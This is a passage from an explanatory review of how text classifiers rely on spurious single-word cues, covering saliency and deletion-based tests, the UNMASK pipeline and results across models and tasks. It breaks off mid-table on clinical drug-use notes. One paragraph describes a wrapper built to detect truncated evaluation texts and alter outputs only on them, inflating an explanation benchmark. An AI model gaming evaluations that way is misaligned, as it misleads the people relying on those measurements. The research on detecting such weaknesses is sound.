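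Saliency maps give each token a score, which can be calculated in several ways. Gradient methods measure how fast the model's output changes as the token's vector changes. One version takes the length of that gradient, and another multiplies the gradient by the vector itself. The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME blanks out random sets of words, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula to them.

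These methods can disagree completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which one method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling one. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could conclude that it did or that it didn't, depending on the method.

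To test which saliency maps are reliable, Bastings and colleagues added training examples in which made-up tokens determined the label. BERT then scored at least 99.7% on test texts where only these tokens indicated the label, while a BERT trained without them scored 50%, so a correct saliency map had to rank the planted tokens highest. With a single planted token, gradient length ranked it first in 99% of texts, but the gradient multiplied by the token's vector did so in only 29% to 59%, depending on the dataset. For the LSTM, an older type of network, multiplying the gradient by the vector gave perfect results, while gradient length was erratic.

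Those tokens determined the label by themselves, and a word that only influences the label alongside other words is probably harder to find. Gradient length also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a word raises or lowers a label's probability.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on product reviews in which every text containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words with vectors closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included "disappointing" and "fooled". Their score for this drift was 67.4 for "movie", against 0.09 when the training data did not have the bias. Calculating the score requires a reference model trained on data without the spurious link, which a hospital is unlikely to have.

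### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A saliency map ranks the words in a text but does not show how much of the prediction the top few carry. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measure this by deleting words and by keeping nothing else. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label j for the whole text x. Let r be the chosen words, and x∖r the text without them. Then

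comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Suppose a classifier gives a note a 0.90 probability of drug use. The probability falls to 0.30 when "smokes" is removed and to 0.85 when only "smokes" is kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, which shows that the prediction depended on the word. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05. A value near zero means that the word is nearly enough by itself, which is why some later papers reverse the sign. Sparse reliance should produce high comprehensiveness and near-zero sufficiency for one or two words.

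The measures can miss a cue when other words in the note give the same information. If the note also mentions "tobacco" and "two packs a day", deleting "smokes" might lower the probability only to 0.88, even though the classifier relies only on references to smoking.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found this kind of redundancy in film reviews. Their BERT classifier's confidence averaged 86% when it received only the top-ranked tenth of the tokens and 78% when it received only the other nine-tenths, so the top-ranked tokens were hardly necessary for a confident prediction.

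DeYoung and colleagues also used comprehensiveness to compare word rankings, averaging it over deletions of between 1% and 50% of the tokens. On sentence pairs from SNLI, the words that LIME ranked highest scored 0.437. The words with the most attention scored 0.105, barely better than randomly chosen words, which scored 0.081.

Both measures depend on how a model handles fragments that no doctor would write. Hsia and colleagues exploited this with a wrapper that recognises cut-down texts and changes the model's output only for those. Comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions on whole reviews stayed the same. A classifier without such a wrapper may also behave oddly on a one-word note, and its accuracy on real notes would not reveal this.

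### Opposite-class subsets

An opposite-class subset consists of real test examples, rather than fragments, that contain a cue but have the label the cue does not predict. For "smokes", these are the 140 notes that mention smoking but do not document drug use. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 42 of these notes (30%) but only 28 of the 560 other non-users' notes (5%). It classifies 90% of all non-users' notes correctly, but most of its false positives are notes that mention smoking.

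Gururangan and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They called a test pair easy if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly, and hard if it had not. The best of three pre-BERT models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypotheses.

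Hard pairs may also be hard for other reasons, such as odd wording or a debatable label. At the hospital, smokers who do not use drugs may be more likely than other non-users to drink heavily, so the classifier may be reacting to mentions of alcohol. A legitimate keyword can produce the same gap, as "heroin" would if the classifier often attributed a brother's drug use to the patient. The subset also shrinks as the cue gets stronger, leaving the fewest examples for testing the most dangerous cues.

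### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes the cue and leaves the rest of the note the same. For example, a tester can change "smokes a pack a day" to "has never smoked" and compare the classifier's predictions on the two versions. Anything the note says about drug use or alcohol is unchanged, so it cannot explain a difference between the predictions. If the edit also turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the cue caused that error.

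This is the strongest of the tests, provided that the edit changes only the cue, keeps the correct label the same, and leaves a text that still reads like a real note. People can check these conditions, but checking is slow. One author wrote every edit for Srikanth and Rudinger's 600 examples, and the other validated each one.

### How UNMASK finds and checks cues

UNMASK, the pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava, combines several of these tests and leaves the reading and editing to language models.

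The pipeline starts with 5,000 training examples. GPT-4o reads them in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, the pattern "negation words in the hypothesis" checks for 21 words such as "not", "never" and "didn't". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the pattern's description. For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the pipeline discarded faulty and duplicate ones.

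The next stage is to test each pattern for an association with each label. Fisher's exact test uses the two-by-two table of counts to calculate how likely an association at least as strong would be by chance alone, given the same row and column totals. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 about 26 would be significant even if no pattern were related to any label.

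The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits such false discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts the results up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should then be flukes. On MNLI, a p-value had to be below about 0.004 to pass. A pattern also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and both conditions had to hold again on the 30% of examples that the pipeline had set aside. From the patterns that replicated, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

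The screening stage is the first to use the trained classifier. Following the opposite-class idea, it takes examples whose correct label differs from the label the pattern predicts, and compares how often the classifier chooses the pattern's label when the pattern is present and when it is absent.

GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, with instructions not to simply swap in synonyms. Running the code again confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being shown the intended label, and if its label differs, GPT-4o rewrites the example again.

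The last stage measures what each accepted edit does to the classifier. For example j and the associated label y, the shift is

Δpⱼ = p(y | edited xⱼ) − p(y | original xⱼ)

A paired t-test compares the average shift with its standard error. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

### Results on sentence pairs

On MNLI, 9 of the 10 patterns passed for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. Each pattern had the same result, pass or fail, in all three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

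| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift on BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment (the hypothesis follows) | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
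| Absolute words of opposite meaning | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratios are a poor guide to whether a model uses a pattern. The pattern with the largest effect on BERT has one of the smaller ratios, and the pattern with the highest ratio failed the edit test for both models. All ten patterns had passed the opposite-class screening for both models, so either that screening flags patterns the models don't depend on or the edits miss patterns they do.

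The edits may well have missed a real dependence on the pattern with an odds ratio of 10. Its average shift on BERT, 7.4 points, is larger than that of two patterns that passed, but it failed because only 27 edited pairs were available and the p-value was 0.11. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time. That figure is consistent with a threshold of 0.05. At the pipeline's threshold of 0.01, the power would be nearer 0.15. They still lean towards concluding that the models do not use the pattern, but "not shown to be used" would be a fairer verdict, because the data are about as compatible with a drop of 15 points as with no effect.

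The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported, and dataset statistics could not have shown it. Both models were tested on the same edits, and RoBERTa's shifts stayed below 3 points on three contradiction patterns. For the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, the p-value was 0.91 across 78 pairs.

The ten patterns are lists of words, combinations across two sentences, or measures of overlap and length, and none is a single word. The MNLI results therefore show that BERT uses shortcuts, but they do not show that one word is enough to decide its answer.

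### The null result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same pipeline on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (short sentences) and IMDB (full-length reviews). It again found ten patterns in each, all lists of sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples for the editing test, and none passed. Removing the words lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB.

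This fits their view that sentiment words are part of what the label measures, and it is a useful check that the pipeline does not flag every strong correlation. Their further claim that the models have learned to ignore these words is too strong.

The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that called a film "excellent" still had to praise it in some other way afterwards. A classifier that decided each review on a single word of praise could have depended entirely on "excellent" before the edit and on its replacement afterwards. Its output would hardly have changed, as long as it recognised both words. The null result is therefore evidence against a particular dependence on the listed words, but hardly any evidence against reliance on only a few words in each review. Deleting "excellent" without replacing it, as the comprehensiveness measure does, would test that better.

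Long reviews are also a problem because the text left after removing an important word usually contains plenty of other opinion, so a classifier that was 99% confident may stay that confident.

Low statistical power seems less likely to explain this result than it did for the 27 sentence pairs, because the average shifts are so close to zero. But half of the SST-2 patterns had too few examples to include, and the experiment used only one model and one training run. It also had no positive control. Ravuru and Srivastava could have planted a spurious word in the reviews, as Bastings and colleagues did, to test whether the pipeline would detect it.

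Their explanation also fits badly with their results on toxic online comments. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, yet removing them lowered BERT's probability of the toxic label by 67 points, the largest shift of all. The size of the shift may depend more on how much evidence remains in the text than on whether the removed word is part of the label's meaning.

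### What the edits leave open

One of the MNLI edits shows how hard it is to change a single property. The original hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because no one knows how to build it. GPT-4o removed "all" twice from the premise and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". The code counted the negation as removed because "cannot" is not among the 21 words it checks for. A classifier that responds to negation in general would still detect it, so the measured shift may be too small.

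Other errors would make the shift too large. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that 5 had not fully preserved the label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect classifier would lower its probability of contradiction from 1 to 0 on those pairs. The average shift would then be −10 points without any shortcut, which is as large as most of the shifts in the table. The errors the reviewer found were mild, so the distortion is probably much smaller. RoBERTa's near-zero shifts on three of the contradiction patterns also suggest that the edits for those patterns were sound, since a change in meaning should have shifted both models' predictions. This check cannot be used for the six patterns on which both models shifted.

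The pipeline sometimes removes several patterns in one edit, and the full shift then counts towards each of them. The temple edit, for example, removed four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the shifts as upper limits on what any one pattern contributes. With the toxic comments, they also tried removing one pattern at a time. Interjections, which had appeared to account for 24 points on BERT, then failed the test.

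Finally, the pipeline can only find features that can be written in a line of code, which Ravuru and Srivastava say excludes topic and style, among others. At the invented hospital, it could test "smokes", and probably a list of tobacco words, but not poverty, even if the classifier had learned to recognise poverty from a dozen faint signs in each note.

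## How widely reliance on single words appears in general text

Most tests for surface cues use film reviews, online comments or pairs of sentences, not medical text. They cover enough tasks and models to give some idea of how widely models rely on single words. But several of the best-known results concern many weak cues acting together, or cues in the data that the model hardly uses.

### Early findings, 2018 to 2022

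No single word explains much of the success of Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI. The five words most strongly linked to contradiction each occurred in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictory hypotheses. The most common of the corresponding five words for MNLI occurred in 7.6% of its contradictory hypotheses.

The clues were this varied because the paid writers used several shortcuts. They might replace "dog" with "animal" to write a sentence that followed from the premise. They added a reason or purpose to make a sentence neutral, and often used a negation to write a contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the sample answers for a premise about two dogs in a field included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Length was also a clue, as half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. The study predates BERT, so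 it does not show how pretrained transformers respond to such clues.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, came closer to a single-word result for BERT. Each item in their task has a claim, a reason for it and two warrants, and the model must pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is "other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the incorrect one is "all other search engines redirect to Google". The larger version of BERT reached 77% accuracy in the best of 20 training runs, three points below the average for people without training.

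To find out how, Niven and Kao counted the items in which a word k appears in one warrant but not the other. Calling this number αₖ and the total number of items n, they defined

productivity πₖ = (items among the αₖ where the warrant with k is correct) / αₖ

coverage ξₖ = αₖ / n

The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. BERT trained on the warrants alone still reached 71% at best. A new test set contains each item twice, once in its original form and once with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. Any rule based only on the warrants gets exactly one of the two versions right, so it scores 50%. BERT, trained on the original items and given the full text, averaged 50% on this test set and never exceeded 53%.

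This is strong evidence that BERT was ignoring the arguments, but only weak evidence that it was relying on "not". On the original test set, the word's productivity was 52% and its coverage was 77%. Choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing when the word did not help, would therefore have scored only about 52% (0.77 × 52% + 0.23 × 50%). BERT's 71% on the warrants must have come mostly from other words and combinations of words. Niven and Kao also found that BERT depended on "not" less than two simpler models did, and concluded that it had learned when to ignore the word. With only 1,210 training items, a quarter of the runs failed to learn the task.

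Pretraining may protect a model against some cues. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied word overlap in sentence pairs rather than single-word cues, but their explanation could apply to both. In MNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it. The HANS test set breaks this rule with pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". The table shows accuracy for models trained on MNLI.

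| Model | Ordinary MNLI pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, larger version | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a few counterexamples. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow from it. When they removed the pairs that most clearly broke the overlap rule, accuracy on HANS fell, in most cases to about chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop. The counterexamples also took longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when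 ordinary accuracy stops improving may stop too early.

The protection did not extend to a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Its training set contains 247 pairs of questions that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" On a test set of such pairs, BERT scored 36.1%, compared with 40.6% for the version without pretraining and 39.5% for the larger RoBERTa. Tu and colleagues think these longer, more complex sentences require more counterexamples than the training set contains.

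Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, studied naturally occurring cues. They kept only the stop words (common words such as "and", "of" and "the") in each text, shuffled them and fine-tuned BERT on the result. Across six tasks with two equally common labels, accuracy ranged from 57.8% on emotions in tweets to 77.3% on Yelp reviews. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, BERT reached 63.1% with stop words alone, compared with 66.9% with the full text. Their stop-word list, like other standard lists, includes "not", "no" and "very", so some of this accuracy may come from words that do bear on the label.

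Although a classifier could exploit these associations when it had nothing else, a BERT trained on full film reviews hardly used them, relying mostly on better evidence when it was available. When Liusie and colleagues gave this BERT only shuffled stop words, it scored 57.7%, compared with 60.0% for the same network without pretraining. They also ranked tweets by how strongly their stop words were associated with positive film reviews. The predictions of the network without pretraining clearly followed this ranking, whereas BERT's did so only mildly.

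### How an actor's name can change the label

None of these studies examined how a word affects the label inside a model. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) did this for GPT-2, a small decoder from 2019. They cut film reviews down to two sentences, where possible around an actor's name, and planted one "good" actor in positive reviews and one "bad" actor in negative ones. Planted names appeared in roughly 75 (0.3%) of the 24,862 training reviews. The table gives the accuracy on test reviews with the original name or one of the planted names, averaged over four training runs with different actors.

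| Test reviews | With the "good" actor | With the original actor | With the "bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Accuracy on the same negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when only the name changed, so the name itself caused errors. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name. When they appeared in only 0.1%, and one in five of an actor's reviews carried the opposite label, misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. However, the reviews were only two sentences long, so they contained little other evidence to outweigh a name.

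Eshuijs and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network responsible. Each layer of a transformer computes several attention weightings side by side, known as heads, and adds their outputs to a running total for each token. GPT-2 reads the label from the total at the last position. If z is one head's output there, and u₋ and u₊ are the vectors that the final layer uses to score "negative" and "positive", then

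LD(z) = z · (u₋ − u₊)

measures how far that head pushes the prediction towards "negative".

Eshuijs and colleagues ran each review twice, once with the "bad" actor and once with a random name of the same length and gender, and stored the network's internal vectors from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing the output of one component at a time with its stored version. If the label scores changed a lot, that component had been passing on the effect of the name. One attention head in layer 11 mattered most, and two in layer 10 mattered less. They call these "label heads". With a second round of replacements, they traced the effect back to the feed-forward computation that follows attention, mainly in the first layer, at the position of the name.

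Early computation probably adds features associated with the actor to the name's vector. Much later, a label head likely gives the name a high attention weight and copies a signal for "negative" or "positive" to the last position.

Because GPT-2 is a decoder, the name's vector cannot reflect any words that come after it. If a review begins with excitement about a Morgan Freeman film and ends with the viewer dozing off, the ending does not affect the signal from "Morgan Freeman". Eshuijs and colleagues therefore describe the model as reaching conclusions before it has processed the full context. That is slightly too strong, because the other heads can still add contrary evidence at the last position. When the researchers copied only the signals on this route from the "bad" actor into positive reviews with a random name, accuracy fell by 11.0 points, more than half of the 19.5-point drop caused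 by the "bad" actor's actual name.

Their method for tracing a label back to words, Head-based Token Attribution, follows from this. It selects the heads with a large LD and gives each token i the score

HTA(i) = Σ Aᵢ · LD(xᵢW)

The sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is the attention weight from the last position to token i, xᵢ is the token's vector just before that layer, and W is the table of numbers the head uses to transform that vector. A token scores high only if its vector contains information about the label and the head copies that information. With an LD of 3, a token contributes 1.8 if its attention weight is 0.6, but only 0.03 if the weight is 0.01.

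In tests, this method ranked planted names above random ones about as reliably as LIME did, and it separated their scores more widely. It needed one pass through the network, compared with 3,000 for LIME. In ordinary reviews, it also picked out ratings such as "4/10", a cue that the reviewers had written themselves.

A high score can still be misleading because earlier layers may have added information from preceding words to a token's vector before the head reads it. A full stop, for example, could score high because its vector summarises a whole sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only actors' names, and only in a decoder. The explanation may not apply to BERT, which uses context from both directions, so a name's vector can already reflect "dozed off".

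### Across tasks

The broadest count comes from Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), who fine-tuned five pretrained models on eight classification tasks. They found the three tokens in each text with the highest integrated-gradients scores, and checked whether these were also among the 5% of tokens most strongly associated with the predicted label. Their measure of association was local mutual information:

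LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

By this test, the share of predictions that were "shortcut-cued" ranged from 51% for judging whether sentences are grammatical to 97% for sorting questions by the type of answer they require. For sorting news by topic, the share was above 92% in all five models.

We can learn little about spurious words from these figures, because the test also counts legitimate evidence. Bihani and Rayz give "awesome" in "This is awesome!" as an example of a shortcut. The chance level also isn't 50%, although they treat any figure above that as more than chance. The first factor in the formula favours common words, so tokens picked at random might often qualify.

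The differences between tasks are more informative. Words like "president" and "minister" recur in world news, whereas almost any word can occur in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Some errors also seem to come from keywords. For example, a model classified a story about US relations with "oil-rich" Venezuela as business instead of world news, but it is hard to be sure that "oil-rich" caused the error without testing the story with the word removed.

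Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison by planting a word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, they removed "honestly" from Yelp reviews and then reinserted it in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They did the same for short texts labelled with one of four emotions, from neutral to excitement. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it.

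When the pattern reversed, BERT's accuracy fell from 63% to 36% on Yelp and from 91% to 20% on the emotion data, where random guessing among four labels would get 25% right. The second drop may be larger because short texts give the model less evidence besides the cue. If so, the length of a clinical note may matter as much as its subject.

"Honestly" was only one of seven cues that Zhou and colleagues tested. They sort these into occurrence, style and concept shortcuts:

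- An occurrence shortcut is a word, any of a set of synonyms, or any member of a category such as countries.
- A style shortcut is a manner of writing. They used a language model to rewrite texts formally or casually, or in imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway.
- A concept shortcut is a subject that should not matter. In reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth, they added comments about its smell or appearance.

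All seven misled BERT, lowering its F1 by between 0.13 and 0.49. The test texts for the category cue named countries and cities that had not appeared in training, so BERT could not have relied on a memorised list of names. A search for suspicious single words would probably miss this cue and the styles.

These results, together with Ravuru and Srivastava's failure to find a shortcut among sentiment words, suggest that BERT will readily learn a strong irrelevant cue on many tasks, but they do not show how often ordinary datasets contain a cue that strong. A word that appears in every five-star review and no one-star review tracks the label far more consistently than anything Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI.

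### Across architectures

BERT's successors do not always improve on it. RoBERTa ignored some of the negation patterns that BERT relied on in sentence pairs, but it did worse than BERT at classifying toxic comments in CivilComments, a dataset where comments that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people are more often toxic. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and identity the model handles worst. With ordinary training, Ravuru and Srivastava measured 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa.

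A larger change is to turn the classifier around. BERT is a discriminative classifier: it estimates the probability of each label given the text, p(y | x). A generative classifier estimates how probable the text would be under each label and picks the label with the highest

p(x | y) · p(y)

One can classify a text with GPT-2 by putting each label in front of it in turn and comparing the summed log-probabilities of all the tokens. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that this should reduce reliance on shortcuts, because the model has to account for the whole text and not only the few features that best separate the labels. It reports that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones under realistic distribution shifts, with both images and text.

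In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a paper from Amazon, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for text. They used a language model to rewrite short film reviews in either Generation Z slang or the style of Shakespeare, and paired slang with positive reviews and Shakespeare with negative ones. When 90% of the training reviews followed this pattern, BERT and the generative GPT-2 were both about 90% accurate overall, but worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2.

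On CivilComments, they also tried two hybrid models that they call pseudo-generative. These train on text and label together, as a generative model does, but predict the label in a single step after processing the text. The table shows worst-group accuracy. Models of the first three sizes were not pretrained.

| Classifier | 3.3 million weights | 30 million | 120 million | Standard pretrained model |
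|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38% | 43% | 42% | 45% |
| Generative GPT-2 | 0% | 27% | 37% | 33% |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2 | 4% | 53% | 54% | 41% |
| Pseudo-generative masked model | 0% | 48% | 44% | 50% |

The fully generative version was the worst or joint worst in every column. All the hybrids except the pretrained GPT-2 one beat BERT at the two middle sizes. Since each language experiment used a single random seed, differences of a few points may not mean much.

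BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their pretraining and in how they process text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the generative formula. To isolate it, Kasa and colleagues trained two small networks, of about 17,000 and 18,000 weights, on artificial numerical data. The generative network again had lower worst-group accuracy, and its performance fell almost to chance as they added irrelevant inputs. They argue that this happens because a generative model must learn everything that tends to accompany a label, including the spurious cue, while a discriminative model can ignore whatever it doesn't need. The results disprove the idea that generative classifiers are immune to spurious cues, though Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show generative classifiers are always worse.

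It also does not settle the question for single words. A Shakespearean style affects nearly every token, so a generative classifier adds up dozens of small differences that all favor the same label. A single word contributes much less. In the invented hospital, "smokes" appears in 80% of drug users' notes and 20% of the others, so it would add roughly ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.4, to the score for drug use. A few other words could outweigh that. A generative classifier might therefore be less affected by "smokes" than by a change in style, but Kasa and colleagues did not test a single-word cue.

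### Across model size and date

If reliance on single words were only a weakness of small models, it should fade as models grow. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same data as BERT, which has 110 million parameters. The table shows how far F1 fell when they reversed the cue.

| Cue | Dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
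| "Honestly" | Yelp | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56* | 0.10 |
| "Honestly" | Emotions | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11* | 0.23 |
| Any of 15 synonyms | Yelp | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14* | 0.01 |
| Any of 15 synonyms | Emotions | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Country or city | Yelp | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07* | 0.02* |
| Country or city | Emotions | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | Yelp | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
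| Shakespeare or Hemingway | Emotions | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

*Not statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, and the country and city cue hardly affected them. Their losses did not fall steadily with model size, and the figures are too unstable to support a trend in either direction. With "honestly" in Yelp reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model lost 0.56 and the 7-billion-parameter model only 0.04, but the larger loss is not statistically significant, which suggests that the result varied a great deal between runs. On the emotion data, the 7-billion-parameter model lost more.

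A small drop can also mean that a model learned little overall. Llama 2 7B had not learned to use "honestly" as a cue for Yelp ratings, but it had also learned the task less well than BERT. On reviews where the word still matched the rating, its F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for BERT.

The strength of the cue had a clearer effect than size. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, another method for scoring tokens, to measure how much "honestly" pushed BERT towards a five-star rating. The score was 1.58 when every five-star training review contained the word. It fell to 0.53 when they reduced all the insertion rates by a fifth.

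The evidence on model size is mixed. In Tu and colleagues' tests, larger models did better on HANS. But *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that larger models were more likely to follow a shortcut planted in a prompt's worked examples, even if it appeared only once. High-quality prompts did not help. One explanation for both results is that larger models learn more from a few examples. They would then make better use of examples that break a spurious rule, but also pick up the rule faster when every example follows it.

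*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers have studied negation words most, but that language models responding to prompts are more likely to rely on content words and short phrases than on stop words.

Larger models did not rely less on cues from sentence structure either. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the usual structure, but when the structure was borrowed from another kind of fact, they completed 42%, 51% and 40%, from smallest to largest model.

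To separate structure from vocabulary, Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?". The models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time, which a shortcut based on those words would not explain. But accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words of the right type filled the same pattern, so the models apparently needed a fairly normal sentence as well as the familiar structure.

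Shaib and colleagues also tested commercial models on existing tasks. For tweet sentiment, they counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% with familiar templates to 36% with unfamiliar ones, even with synonyms in place of the original words. Some of this drop would appear even if sentence structure played no role, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail again with a close synonym. Shaib and colleagues call the result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on those templates. Llama 4 Maverick showed no drop on the same comparison, and a drop of only 3 points on sentence pairs.

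Tests from 2026 have moved towards agents and reasoning, and few of them concern labels. The closest recent analogue to a single-word cue is a marker that affected an agent's choice of tool. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained the agent by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions and mathematics problems, with web search and Python as tools. Some of the factual questions contained a meaningless marker. When the marker later appeared in mathematics problems, the agent made many more unnecessary searches. A similar marker for code, added to the mathematics problems in training, caused almost no extra use of Python on one set of factual questions and only a slight increase on another, although the training data was equally imbalanced. The difference may be related to the agent's progress during training, when it improved steadily at the factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics.

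*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied small arithmetic problems in which certain numbers often reveal the answer without the intermediate step. Models skipped the step more often when one of these numbers was present. These numbers affect the calculation, so they are not comparable to an irrelevant word in a review.

No published test seems to isolate the effect of a single irrelevant word on the labels assigned by a frontier model from late 2025 or 2026, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Even the newest classification studies mostly use old models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their results apply to the encoders that hospitals still fine-tune, but are a poor basis for predicting the behaviour of a far larger model, especially one that receives instructions instead of thousands of labelled examples. A model that writes out its reasoning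 might disregard "honestly" as irrelevant to the rating, or it might follow the cue and give some other reason. Running the same text with and without the word would show whether it affected the label, which the explanation alone would not.

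## Words that change predictions on clinical notes

The invented hospital's link between "smokes" and drug use has a real counterpart. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested whether language models could identify drug use in social-history notes. The models wrongly identified drug use far more often when the patient drank or smoked.

### Alcohol, smoking and drug use

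The notes came from the MIMIC-III part of the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), in which annotators marked each mention of alcohol, tobacco and drug use as current, past or absent. The models first picked out the words in a note that referred to drug use, then chose a status from a multiple-choice list. Among notes in which the annotators found either no drug use or no statement about it, the false-positive rate is the share that a model labelled "current" or "past".

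Among these notes, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, prompted without examples, flagged 66.2% of those that documented alcohol use and 28.8% of those that did not. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%.

The table splits the 367 notes without documented drug use into groups by what else they documented. The groups are small enough to work out the counts from the published percentages.

| False-positive rate | Neither (146 notes) | Smoking only (76) | Alcohol only (59) | Both (86) |
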